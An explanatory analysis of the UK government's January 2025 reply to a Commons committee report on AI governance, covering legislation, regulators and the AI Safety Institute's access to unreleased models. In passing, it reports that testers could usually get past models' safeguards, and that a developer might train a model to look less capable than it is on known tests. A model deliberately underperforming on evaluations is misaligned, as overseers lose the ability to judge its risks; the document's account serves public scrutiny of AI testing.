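# The UK government's response to the Commons committee report on the governance of AI (May 2024 report, January 2025 reply)

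## What the committee asked the government in May 2024

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote the UK government's reply to a report by a committee of MPs on how the country should govern artificial intelligence (AI). The reply came out on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report and under a new government. It appeared as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), House of Commons paper HC 591.

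A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines the work of a government department. It takes evidence and publishes a report with recommendations. By convention, the government then has two months to respond, according to UK Parliament's *Government response to the decision made by the Home Affairs Committee*. The committee may print the response as its own special report, with an HC number, or ministers may lay it before Parliament as a command paper, with a CP number.

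Nobody can enforce the deadline. In June 2026, when an MP complained that the health department had ignored witnesses to an inquiry into cosmetic procedures, the chair replied, "I have no power to compel the Department to produce a response" (*Point of Order*, in Hansard, the official record of debates). The recommendations are not binding either. *Ministers reject MPs' proposals on cross-department data sharing* (Dunton, 2025) describes a close parallel to the AI case, in which another committee addressed its May 2024 report to whoever won the election and the new government rejected three of the main proposals. A committee can hope for a public written answer. The science committee relied on this, and several of its recommendations on AI are requests for information.

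### The inquiry and the policy it examined

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee opened its inquiry on 20 October 2022 and closed it with its report *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), paper HC 38. By then it had received over 100 written submissions, heard 33 witnesses and visited Boston, Washington and Brussels. Six of its eleven members, including the chair, Greg Clark, were Conservatives, so the criticism of the Conservative government's policy came from a committee with a Conservative majority.

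UK Parliament's list of the inquiry's publications, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, includes an interim report dated 31 August 2023 and a government response dated 16 November 2023. That response, HC 248, answers the interim report and comes from the previous government, but it is easy to mistake for the January 2025 reply.

The committee examined a policy that the government had set out in a white paper in March 2023. Existing regulators, such as Ofcom for communications and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, were to apply five principles in their own fields. AI systems should be safe and secure, open enough for people to understand how they work, and fair. Someone should be accountable for them, and people they harm should be able to challenge the outcome. Ministers did not want a single AI regulator or a general AI law. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose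 models of the time, spanned all the regulators' fields, so the government relied on voluntary commitments from their developers, which were public promises that no law enforced.

In the white paper, the government anticipated one small piece of legislation, a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. In its interim report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked for a tightly focused bill in the King's Speech of November 2023, which set out the government's programme for the coming session of Parliament. The committee warned that, with an election due in 2024, delay risked leaving the UK behind the European Union and the United States. In its reply, HC 248, the government refused to rush, and the King's Speech included no AI bill.

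On 13 December 2023, Clark asked Michelle Donelan, then the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, how a one-clause bill could stifle innovation when it would only hold regulators to the government's own principles (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Donelan thought it "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect alone. She said every government would have to legislate eventually, but a law takes about a year to pass in Britain and the next models were due within six months. That is a fair argument for doing something quicker first, but a weaker one for not starting on a bill, since Parliament would still be slower than developers a year later.

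In February 2024 ministers explained when they would change their minds. The document was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), command paper CP 1019, which responds to the public consultation on the white paper and has nothing to do with the committee's report. In it the department accepted that every country would in the end need binding requirements, that is, legal duties on developers. It even conceded that competition between companies might pull their incentives away from the public good. But it would consider legislating only if

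- existing mitigations were no longer adequate;
- it had identified interventions that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
- it was not sufficiently confident that all relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- it was confident that mandatory measures would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

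The committee quoted the first four of these in its report but left out the fifth, which is arguably the hardest to meet. All five are matters of judgement. CP 1019 also proposes more measurable thresholds, based on the computing power used to train a model ("compute") and its scores in tests of risky capabilities, but these would determine which developers a future law covered, not when the government should introduce one.

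### The requests on legislation and regulators

That gap is what the committee went for. Its three recommendations on legislation are in paragraphs 33 to 35 of the 2024 report.

Paragraph 33 makes the general recommendation that the next government "should stand ready to introduce new AI-specific legislation" if regulators' activity, existing law and developers' voluntary commitments prove insufficient to deal with current and potential harms. This is milder than the committee's August 2023 demand for a bill in the next parliamentary session. The condition is close to the one ministers had already set themselves, and a government could accept the recommendation without doing anything.

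In paragraph 34, the committee asked the government to say more in its response about the criteria that would trigger a decision to legislate, "including which model performance indicators, training requirements such as compute power or other factors" it would take into account. In paragraph 35, it asked the next government to lay before Parliament a quarterly review of how well the current approach was working, what changes in the technology bore on the criteria, and whether the criteria had been met. A minister who had to report every quarter against a published threshold would find it difficult to keep saying it was too early to legislate. The committee did not propose the criteria itself, so the reviews depended on the government first providing them.

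The committee cited a *Financial Times* report from April 2024 that officials were "beginning to craft new legislation", which would probably limit the production of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

The committee's first complaint about regulation concerned a gap analysis, a check of whether existing regulators have the powers they need to deal with AI. The committee had recommended one in its interim report. In December 2023 Donelan told the committee that the work was continuous and that "we have not done it as formally as you are identifying". Clark wanted it done systematically and shared. The government then promised, in CP 1019, to review gaps in powers and remits. In paragraph 41 the committee asked the next government to do the analysis, publish the results as soon as practicable, and propose any legislation needed to close the gaps.

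The committee also complained that regulators had too little money. CP 1019 had announced £10 million to build up their expertise in AI. The committee divided the sum equally among the 14 regulators that ministers had asked for AI plans, and calculated that each would get about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. It called the funding "clearly insufficient" and asked for more, perhaps with the help of a levy on industry. A regulator does not need to match a company's turnover to regulate it, so the testimony of Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, is better evidence. She told the committee that Ofcom had been under a flat cash cap for years and would need new resources if the government asked it to do more on AI.

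### AISI and the Bletchley Park agreement

The government also set up a body for the voluntary part of its policy. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2023), it launched the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, later called the Frontier AI Taskforce, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. AISI has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. Early plans included access to models, and in June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would offer UK researchers early access to new ones, according to Morrison, in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*.

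*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The evaluations were to check, among other things, whether a system could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons, had weak safeguards, or had abilities that might let it escape human control. AISI "is not a regulator", and it would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a decision to release one. The argument for having AISI was that developers otherwise test their own products. Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, told the committee that relying on companies alone gave the government "some pause for thought", because companies have commercial motives and would be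 assessing their own work.

A tester with no legal powers can examine an unreleased model only if the developer allows it. Access therefore depends largely on what the developers agreed to at Bletchley Park, and accounts of that differ.

Ministers described a firm agreement on testing AI models before release. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced that governments and AI companies had reached "a landmark agreement" to work together on this testing. The UK government's press release of the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), quotes him calling it "historic". Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records that the Commons heard a week later of "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models". A written statement that day from the Department for Science, Innovation and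 Technology (DSIT), UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), went further and welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance" to let the AI Safety Institute test their frontier models before deployment. By February 2024, DSIT wrote in CP 1019 that leading companies had "pledged to provide the Institute with priority access to their systems".

The summit's own text, the UK government's chair's statement *Safety Testing* (2023), is much softer. It was made in the name of ten countries, the European Union and developers including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. These participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. They acknowledged that the risks of new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. Governments recognised an increasing role in seeing that outside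 evaluations take place, but for models "developed within their countries", which for most of the listed companies means the United States. A further clause preserves the responsibilities of governments in countries where a model is only deployed. All the participants expressed a "shared ambition" to put these points into practice.

The statement contains no promise by a named company to show AISI an unreleased model, and it doesn't specify how long before release testing should happen or how deep the access should go. The developers may well have promised more in the room, and the written statement of 9 November reads as if they had. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak at the summit, gave the committee another version, that nine developers had agreed to pre-deployment testing with governments "for the most extreme risks". But any firmer promises were left out of the published text, so nobody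 could hold a developer to them. The arrangement was voluntary in any case, as Bracknell News noted in its summit report, and Sunak himself thought binding requirements would probably be necessary later.

### The requests on access to unreleased models

In December 2023 Donelan told the committee that AISI had tested some earlier models but not the next generation, because those were not ready. On 17 April 2024, with new releases imminent, Clark asked her in the Commons whether AISI had had access to the new models "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", and whether developers had made changes when AISI requested them. Donelan replied that AISI was the first body in the world to be testing models both before and after deployment, but she would not name the models because that was "highly commercially sensitive information" (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024).

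Two days later the news outlet Politico published "Rishi Sunak struggles to implement his 'landmark' AI testing deal". According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's summary in paragraph 88, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed pre-release testing, of its Gemini model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to give access to unreleased models. The story does not contradict Donelan, because early access to Gemini alone would make her answer true. That is a reason for wanting the names.

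In paragraph 90, the committee said it was "concerned by suggestions" that AISI had been unable to access unreleased models, and added: "If true, this would undermine the delivery of the Institute's mission". Its evidence was one press report and a minister's refusal to go into detail, and it did not claim to know more. AISI had published results for five models a few days earlier, but all five were already available to the public.

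What it wanted from the government was disclosure. Paragraph 91 concerns the models that AISI had tested before release. The government should confirm

- which models these were;
- the nature of the testing;
- a summary of the findings;
- whether the developers made any changes as a result;
- whether AISI asked any developer for changes that it then declined to make.

The last item, a list of declined changes, is the most pointed because it would show whether AISI's access to models made any difference to what the public got. A list of tested models would show only that AISI had access.

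In paragraph 92, the committee asked the government to confirm which models AISI had been unable to test and why. If any developer had refused access, the government should name it and give the developer's justification. The committee wrote that a refusal would contravene "the reported agreement" at Bletchley Park. "Reported" was well chosen, given the chair's statement, but the word is missing from the press release, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which refers only to "the agreement". In the release, Clark said that developers had agreed to submit new models to AISI. The committee did not ask in either paragraph for a power to compel access. It intended publicity as the sanction, which would work only if ministers were willing to embarrass companies whose goodwill AISI depended on.

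The committee published the report on 28 May 2024. It had tried to make its conclusions "futureproof", and addressed them to whoever was in government after the general election. Parliament dissolved two days later. That also ended the committee, as the publishers' trade body, the PPA, noted in *New report* (2024).

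## The reply of January 2025 on legislation and regulators

By convention, the government was due to reply to the committee by the end of July 2024. But Labour won the general election on 4 July, replacing the ministers who would have written the reply, and by the deadline the committee no longer existed. Peter Kyle became Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. A new committee began work later in the year under the Labour MP Chi Onwurah, who had helped Kyle develop some of the department's policies when both were in opposition.

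The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the reply as its First Special Report, HC 591, on 10 January 2025. That was 227 days after the 2024 report, and it is the only date for the reply in Parliament's record. People often date the reply to 2024, probably because it has the same main title as the report.

The government's reply to the previous committee's report on insect decline was also delayed. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published it on 7 February, four weeks after the AI reply. The election explains the delay over the summer better than the delay in the autumn. Kyle commissioned three reviews of digital and AI policy in his first week in office, and by early December he could tell the new committee roughly what an AI law would do.

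### From the manifesto to the King's Speech

Labour had a plan for frontier AI before the committee reported. In February 2024 Kyle said that a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their testing data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, written before the election, describes the same plan as keeping the content of the companies' voluntary commitments but making sure that the companies met them and released their safety data.

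The Labour Party's manifesto, *Change* (2024), was briefer. It promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", in the passage that Computer Weekly quoted. It also promised a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes and a new Regulatory Innovation Office, but it no longer mentioned test data. Akin Gump's *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024), published on the same day as the manifesto, 13 June, pointed out that Labour had not confirmed which companies it meant.

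The promise became government policy in the King's Speech of 17 July, but in somewhat less firm terms. The government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to impose requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The official text, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), names no bill in this sentence, although the sentence just before it names the Employment Rights Bill in brackets. Euronews (2024) reported that observers had widely expected a bill, and UKTN's *King's Speech UK AI legislation plans explained* (2024) called the wording a path to legislation but not an explicit commitment. Bird & Bird observed that the background notes did not indicate what the law would contain.

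Kyle had given some of this detail on 3 December 2024, five weeks before the reply, in a session published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). When Allison Gardner, a member of the committee, asked him for the key components of the bill, he said it would put the developers' "voluntary code" on a statutory footing without changing it, and make AISI an arm's-length body that ministers could not easily interfere with. He was anxious to reassure the industry, "which might be listening", that he was not changing the level of regulation the code had already reached.

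There was no single code, however, and Kyle later had the transcript corrected to refer to "the voluntary commitments agreed at the AI Safety Summits". That makes his assurance harder to rely on. Whatever companies promised at later summits, the text from Bletchley Park contains mostly shared ambitions and statements about what is important. To turn those into legal duties, ministers would first have to decide what they required, and in doing so would be setting a level of regulation.

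Kyle wanted to legislate because the technology is so powerful. He did not think any politician could go on television and justify leaving such power to a voluntary code among the companies. He didn't accuse any developer of breaking its word, and he praised those that were working with AISI. His argument for a law is reasonable, because companies that are keeping a promise lose little when it becomes compulsory, and the public gains some protection if one of them changes its mind. But such a law would matter mainly if a developer broke its promise, so its value would depend almost entirely on enforcement, and Kyle did not describe how it would be enforced.

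### Binding requirements and a consultation

DSIT answered each of the committee's 62 recommendations, according to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon. On legislation, the department repeated the language of the King's Speech and said it would shortly consult on "highly targeted" legislation to establish "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems", as quoted in Wiggin's *Governance of AI*. Six months after taking office, the government had added a consultation to its manifesto pledge and otherwise changed only "regulation" to "requirements" and "models" to "systems".

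Much was still open, including which models the law would cover. DSIT left that to the consultation, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Radmore, in *Government responds on governance of AI*, describes the target as the "still small number" of organisations building frontier systems, a number that could grow. A statute needs a more precise test than a manifesto phrase like "the handful of companies", one that a company can apply to itself. The previous government had suggested two in CP 1019, training compute and measured capabilities. Compute is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Capabilities are more closely related to the risk, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it.

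The duties were also unclear. Whittaker, Wiggin and A&O Shearman all report the promise of requirements, but not what a developer would have to do. Kyle's idea of compulsory sharing of test data, the most concrete proposal Labour had made, does not appear in their summaries. Nor do they identify an enforcer. AISI was the obvious candidate, but DSIT wanted to give it a statutory footing to strengthen its part in *voluntary* collaboration with developers, which suggests a role other than enforcement. The consultation was promised "shortly", but there was no date for a bill.

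### How far the government and the committee agreed

DSIT presented its promise as agreement with the committee. A&O Shearman and SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) both summarise the reply as agreement that the UK needs AI-specific legislation.

The committee had asked only that the government be ready to legislate if the existing approach proved insufficient, or "as and when appropriate", as the law firm Lewis Silkin put it in its summary, *Governing the ungovernable*. Nobody had since established that the approach was insufficient. The government went further than the committee and credited it with the conclusion. This was convenient for a Labour government because the committee that wrote the report had a Conservative majority.

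The committee had demanded a bill in August 2023, and in its 2024 report it still wanted the "swift establishment of a domestic framework" for the problems it had identified, a passage that Whittaker quotes. Its members would probably have welcomed a good bill, but they and the new ministers disagreed about the reason for one. The committee wanted a decision based on evidence about how voluntary commitments and existing regulators were performing. Kyle thought the technology was too powerful for the decision to wait for that evidence.

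This difference affected the committee's two more demanding requests, for published criteria that would trigger legislation and for a quarterly review of whether they had been met. Whittaker's summary, the fullest of those by the law firms, mentions neither. On legislation, it reports only the plan to place requirements on developers and to consult. Wiggin, A&O Shearman and SCL do not mention the requests either. These omissions are poor evidence of how DSIT worded its answer, because a summary can easily leave out a polite refusal. They are better evidence that DSIT did not grant the requests, because a law firm would tell its clients about a numerical threshold for new law or a promise to report to Parliament four times a year.

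The promise of a law seems to have displaced the criteria and the reviews, since a minister who has already decided to legislate does not need criteria for when to do so. Parliament still needed the reviews, because the existing approach would stay in force until a bill passed, which Donelan had estimated would take about a year. The criteria would also have been a good starting point for deciding whom the law should cover. Under the previous government, MPs could ask whether ministers thought a list of conditions, however vague, had been met. The new promise was firmer but came with no conditions or deadline, so MPs had little to measure a delay against if the bill was late.

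### The regulators keep AI in use

The binding requirements were for the development of the most powerful models. For everything else, the government kept the policy it had inherited from the Conservatives, including their label, a "pro-innovation approach". DSIT wrote that "in most cases" existing expert regulators were "best placed to apply rules to the use of AI", because they knew the contexts in which people used it.

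Kyle had explained the division to the committee in December. AISI would deal with the safety of frontier models before their release, and once a technology was in use "it becomes the responsibility of every regulator". He said AI would affect radiography, household energy and office work, and he did not want a law that tried to name every possible use and ended up over-regulating them. Bird & Bird noted that the European Union's AI Act has a far broader scope.

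Gardner doubted that the handover between regulators would be smooth. She gave the example of health care, where the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees a device's development and the Care Quality Commission then inspects the service that uses it. An AI product can keep changing after the first regulator has finished with it. She warned of "little glitches and gaps" between the two, and said that harms can grow as use of a product grows. Onwurah suggested that Kyle write to the committee about it. The gap analysis should have found this kind of problem, but Kyle's evidence about that analysis changed. He told the committee that the government had tasked every regulator with assessing how non-frontier AI would affect its sector, and that his department would help any regulator that lacked the skills. In the clarification he later attached to this passage, he did not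 mention any assessment. He included the general statement about expert regulators being best placed, which DSIT used again in the reply.

The new element was the Regulatory Innovation Office, which Labour had promised in its manifesto to help regulators update their rules, approve products faster and coordinate on matters that cross their boundaries. Kyle said in December that it was already running inside DSIT. According to SCL, DSIT's reply named the office as a main source of support for regulators, along with advice services such as the AI and Digital Hub. The coordination could help with Gardner's problem, but the office otherwise addressed a different complaint from the committee's. The committee had worried that regulators had too little power and money, while Kyle said he had set up the office so that innovators were not "so bogged down with compliance" that they gave up and went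 abroad.

On most other matters DSIT described work already under way. Whittaker reports no commitment to publish the gap analysis. He reports that the government would provide money to build up regulators' AI capabilities, but gives no figure. The committee wanted every public body to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which they publish records of the algorithmic tools they use. DSIT was making it mandatory for central departments and about 85 arm's-length bodies, and would only recommend it to the rest of the public sector while it looked at ways of "further embedding and enforcing" it. Kyle had told the committee that the previous government published "very few" of these records. DSIT also said that the government's AI incubator had worked on around 50 projects but did not list all of them publicly, although the committee had asked for a full list of pilots. On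 many topics, including copyright, privacy, liability and jobs, DSIT pointed to work elsewhere in government or by regulators. A separate consultation on copyright was already open.

### The action plan response three days later

On Monday 13 January the government published another response, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), command paper CP 1242. It is easy to confuse with HC 591 because DSIT published both within four days and both cover AI legislation, regulators and AISI. CP 1242 responds to recommendations from Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative at the Bletchley Park summit, rather than from a select committee. The new government had commissioned Clifford within days of the election to write a plan for economic growth through AI. He made 50 recommendations, and the government agreed to nearly all of them in a table with a delivery date for each.

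The consultation on legislation appears under recommendation 23, which is about supporting AISI. DSIT would consult on a law "to provide regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth" and to protect the country from the critical risks of the next generation of the most powerful models. Growth now comes before safety, and the phrase "binding requirements" does not appear. In the section on regulation, the government wrote that it "will set out its approach on AI regulation", although it had described that approach to a committee of MPs three days earlier.

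CP 1242 gives the date "Spring 2025" in its entry for recommendation 23. Whittaker took this as the date for the consultation that DSIT had promised "shortly" in HC 591. That is the natural reading, but the entry also covers AISI's funding and its future as a statutory body, so the date is not attached to the consultation alone. Anyone holding ministers to a timetable would have to cite CP 1242, not the reply to the committee.

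CP 1242 is also more definite about regulators' funding. Before the 2025 Spending Review, each government department was to work out with its regulators what AI skills they would need, and DSIT would assess the results with the Treasury's support, again by spring 2025. This is the closest either document comes to the gap analysis, but it covers skills and budgets, not the legal powers the committee had also asked about.

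Clifford had also recommended that regulators publish an annual account of how they had enabled AI innovation in their sectors, and the government agreed that departments would ask them for one. The committee, by contrast, had wanted ministers to report to Parliament on whether regulation was working. On 28 January 2026 the Secretary of State wrote to 19 regulators asking for annual reports of the kind Clifford had recommended and for plans by May on enabling "safe AI-powered innovation", according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

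## The reply on the AI Safety Institute and access to unreleased models

The committee had asked which unreleased models AISI had tested, what it had found, and which developers had refused it access. According to Whittaker, DSIT replied that AISI was working with multiple developers and with safety institutes in other countries, but that it could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive.

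Wiggin reports that DSIT was also still working on access agreements with frontier developers, for testing both before and after release. That is awkward, fourteen months after Sunak announced a landmark agreement on testing. AISI may only have wanted better terms, or agreements with more companies, but the continuing work fits the soft wording of the summit's text better than ministers' accounts of a promise already made.

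DSIT also mentioned its Central AI Risk Function, a team that was to work with AISI and help other departments reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks, according to SCL. The previous government had already mentioned the team in its November 2023 response to the committee's interim report, as Wiggin noted at the time. The team's work has little to do with the committee's questions about access.

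The committee had praised AISI's recruitment and asked the next government to continue it. The department employed one AI researcher in June 2023, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*. AISI had about two dozen researchers by February 2024 and more than 30 by May.

### What AISI had already published

By January 2025 AISI had published much more than it had when the committee was writing. On 20 May 2024, just before the committee finalised its report, AISI (2024) published results for five language models that people were already using. It had tested how useful they were for cyber attacks, what they knew about chemistry and biology, and how well they could act on their own. It also found that even basic attempts could get round their safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests. AISI identified the models by colours instead of names, according to Tech.eu's *AI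 Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024), so readers could not tell whose safeguards had failed.

The same day, AISI's chair wrote in the progress report that the institute had tested one frontier model before release, as the Chancellor had announced in the Budget. The chair did not name the model but promised to "share more in due course".

In November, AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that the institute had evaluated 16 models in its first year. They named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with AISI to test their most advanced models. They did not say how many of the 16 AISI had tested before release.

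The fullest disclosures came from two joint tests with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. When the two governments announced their partnership in April 2024, they planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, but both tests they published were of unreleased models.

The first model was Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI published the results four weeks later in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The institutes ran separate tests on biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and safeguards. They compared the model with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

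In many of the tests the model worked as an agent. The testers gave it a goal and some software tools in a sealed-off virtual computer, ran each command it proposed, and showed it the result, until it succeeded or ran out of steps. AISI used 47 cyber challenges, 32 of them privately developed. The model solved 36% of the challenges at the level AISI calls "cybersecurity apprentice", against 29% for the best comparison model. Both institutes could usually get past the safeguards, as earlier research had found with other AI systems. AISI withheld its biology findings, so all the published biology findings come from the US institute.

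OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and US AISI and UK AISI published their test results on 18 December in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. They tested three areas this time, leaving out safeguards, and added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models. They found o1 roughly on a par with the others, except that in the US tests it solved three cryptography challenges that none of them had. o1 solved 36% of UK AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, against 46% for the best comparison model.

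That 46% is odd because the four comparison models in December were the same four the institutes had run in November, when none scored above 36% on AISI's apprentice-level tasks. The most likely explanation is that the testers had changed the software around the models. The version of o1 they received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so they adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. The best score among the four comparison models rose by ten points, more than the seven-point lead the upgraded Sonnet had in November.

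The institutes called the findings preliminary and warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI added that readers should not take the results as showing whether a model is safe or appropriate for release. They had a "limited period of access" and expected ordinary users, with more time, to get more out of the model and bypass its safeguards more thoroughly.

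### The committee's questions one by one

The table lists the committee's six questions alongside the published summaries of the reply and the information publicly available by 10 January 2025.

| The committee's question | DSIT's answer, as summarised | Already public |
|---|---|---|
| Which models had AISI tested before release? | AISI works with multiple developers; no list reported | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1; one unnamed model; Gemini, according to Politico |
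| What kind of testing was it? | Many details commercially sensitive | Areas, methods and comparison models for the two joint tests |
| What did AISI find? | Many details commercially sensitive | Headline results of the joint tests, without AISI's biology findings |
| Did developers change anything as a result? | No answer reported | The institutes gave both developers their findings before release |
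| Did any developer decline to make a change? | No answer reported | No information in the joint summaries |
| Who refused access, and why? | Work on access agreements continuing; no names reported | Politico's report of April 2024 |

The public already had decent answers to the first three questions about Sonnet and o1, because the two institutes had published their work. DSIT's reply seems to have added little.

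The question about the kind of testing matters because "tested" covers a wide range. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing that the institute was piloting. The lightest consists of automated tests and takes one to two weeks, including checking and reporting. The middle tier adds manual work, such as new ways of attacking the safeguards. The most intensive can take several weeks and has experts probe the model at length, sometimes alongside studies of whether it helps people complete potentially harmful tasks. Neither joint summary gives the number of days AISI had with the model. A developer that allowed time only for the lightest tier could still truthfully announce that AISI had tested its model.

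The depth of access varies too. AISI wanted versions of models trained only to be helpful, without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, so that it could find out what the models can really do. It also wanted to switch off safeguards, train the models further, and talk regularly with the companies' own testers. MPs could not learn from a list of tested models how much of this access AISI had got.

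The public record did not show whether developers changed anything in response to AISI's findings. Anthropic and OpenAI both had the findings before release, but neither summary includes what they did with them. AISI itself listed improved safeguards among the benefits of outside testing, so it was fair of the committee to ask for an example. If developers never change anything, AISI can still warn the government, but it does not make the models safer.

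DSIT could have helped most on the question of refusals. Of the three developers that Politico had named as holding back in April 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had clearly provided unreleased models by the end of the year. The third, Meta, is not among the three companies that Ilott and Leung named, though they did not present their list as complete. The absence of a test would not prove a refusal. According to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the institute could not evaluate every model, and chose them partly by the computing power used in training and by how accessible they would be. The committee was right to ask for reasons as well as names, because outsiders could not tell whether a developer had refused or AISI had never asked.

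### Confidentiality against public trust

The practical case for secrecy is that AISI had no power to make developers cooperate. An unreleased model is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and news of its abilities or release date could help a competitor. If AISI leaked this information, the developer could stop cooperating. To prevent leaks, AISI gave each main company a code name and each pre-release test a separate one. It also divided its staff into groups that saw only what they needed to.

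There is also a security case for confidentiality, besides the commercial one. AISI kept its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well on them, or to look less capable than it was. Some findings are themselves dangerous, such as a working method of defeating a model's safeguards or a list of the biological tasks it does best. That danger would justify withholding AISI's biology results even if every developer agreed to their publication.

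The committee began by arguing that if developers released models without the promised independent assessment, this would undermine AISI's ability to "secure public trust in the technology". AISI's own documents support this argument. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology founded AISI, it wrote that governments had a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations". AISI later listed checking companies' claims about safety as the first benefit of outside testing, and said that this supported public confidence. An unpublished result can inform ministers, but it can't do much for public confidence.

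MPs also wanted to know, as a matter of accountability, whether the companies were keeping to the Bletchley Park agreement, which ministers had presented to Parliament as an achievement. The reply's statement that collaboration continues doesn't show whether they are.

DSIT's argument is strong when applied to AISI's methods, its more dangerous findings and any model still in development, but weak when applied to the names of models already on sale. The committee asked about tests that AISI had already done, and once the public can use a model, there is little reason to keep secret that AISI saw it shortly before release. The joint tests support this, because the institutes named both developers and published unflattering results about Anthropic's safeguards within a month of release, and the arrangement evidently survived.

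Whether to publish refusals and declined changes is a harder question. A company that risked public criticism for refusing might avoid talking to AISI at all. It might equally decide to agree, as the committee was counting on. DSIT could have compromised, for example by publishing the number of models tested before release, the number of changes AISI had requested and the number developers had declined. There are so few frontier developers that people would try to guess which companies were behind even these totals, but DSIT could then have offered the committee a private briefing. Neither option appears in any of the summaries.

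The government still held this objection in January 2026. When asked about access to particular companies' models, a minister answered that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament.

### What a statutory footing would have secured

The firmest thing DSIT offered on AISI was to put it on a statutory footing. An Act of Parliament would set out AISI's existence and functions, and ministers would need Parliament's agreement to abolish it. In January 2025 AISI was part of DSIT, and no Act required it to exist. Ministers had created it by announcement and could have reorganised or closed it in the same way.

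DSIT's stated purpose was to strengthen AISI's "role leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers and leading international coordination of AI safety", according to the reply as quoted by Wiggin. Parliament can create a body by law without giving it power over anyone else. For AISI to see a model against its developer's wishes, the Act would also have to give it a right of access and impose some penalty for refusing, and that purpose requires neither because the collaboration is voluntary.

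People at the time sometimes wrote as if the two went together. In the headline of *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, a report for the news service MLex, Hersey (2024) described AISI as awaiting "statutory powers". Ilott and Leung called the change a critical step towards "the power and independence required" to improve AI safety over the long term, but did not say what power they meant.

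The change could still have helped with access. Ilott and Leung expected it to give developers long-term clarity about how to work with AISI, and Hersey reported that legislation would make it easier to bring in more companies. This is plausible, because a company that hands over an unreleased model wants to know that the recipient will still exist in two years and what it may do with the information. An Act could settle both points and include strict rules on confidentiality, but it would not help with a developer that did not want outside testing on any terms.

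Making AISI statutory would not have guaranteed its budget either, because ministers could have kept the institute and cut its funding. The previous government had promised to continue AISI's 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade. According to SCL, DSIT said only that it would confirm the funding through upcoming Spending Reviews, in the response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

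The other part of the planned law would have made companies' voluntary commitments binding. This might have given AISI a right to see unreleased models if one of those commitments had been to give it every frontier model before release, but the Bletchley Park text contains no such commitment. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers made commitments that were meant, among other things, to make their approach to safety "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments". A developer could meet that aim by sending documents, without giving access to its models.

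So ministers would have had to write a new duty to provide models for testing, and the summaries of the reply do not mention one. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warned that developers know far more about their own systems than governments do, which makes any binding rule harder to enforce. Testing models before release is one of the few ways a government can narrow that gap. If access stayed voluntary, AISI would have had to enforce or advise on the new requirements using only what the companies chose to show it.

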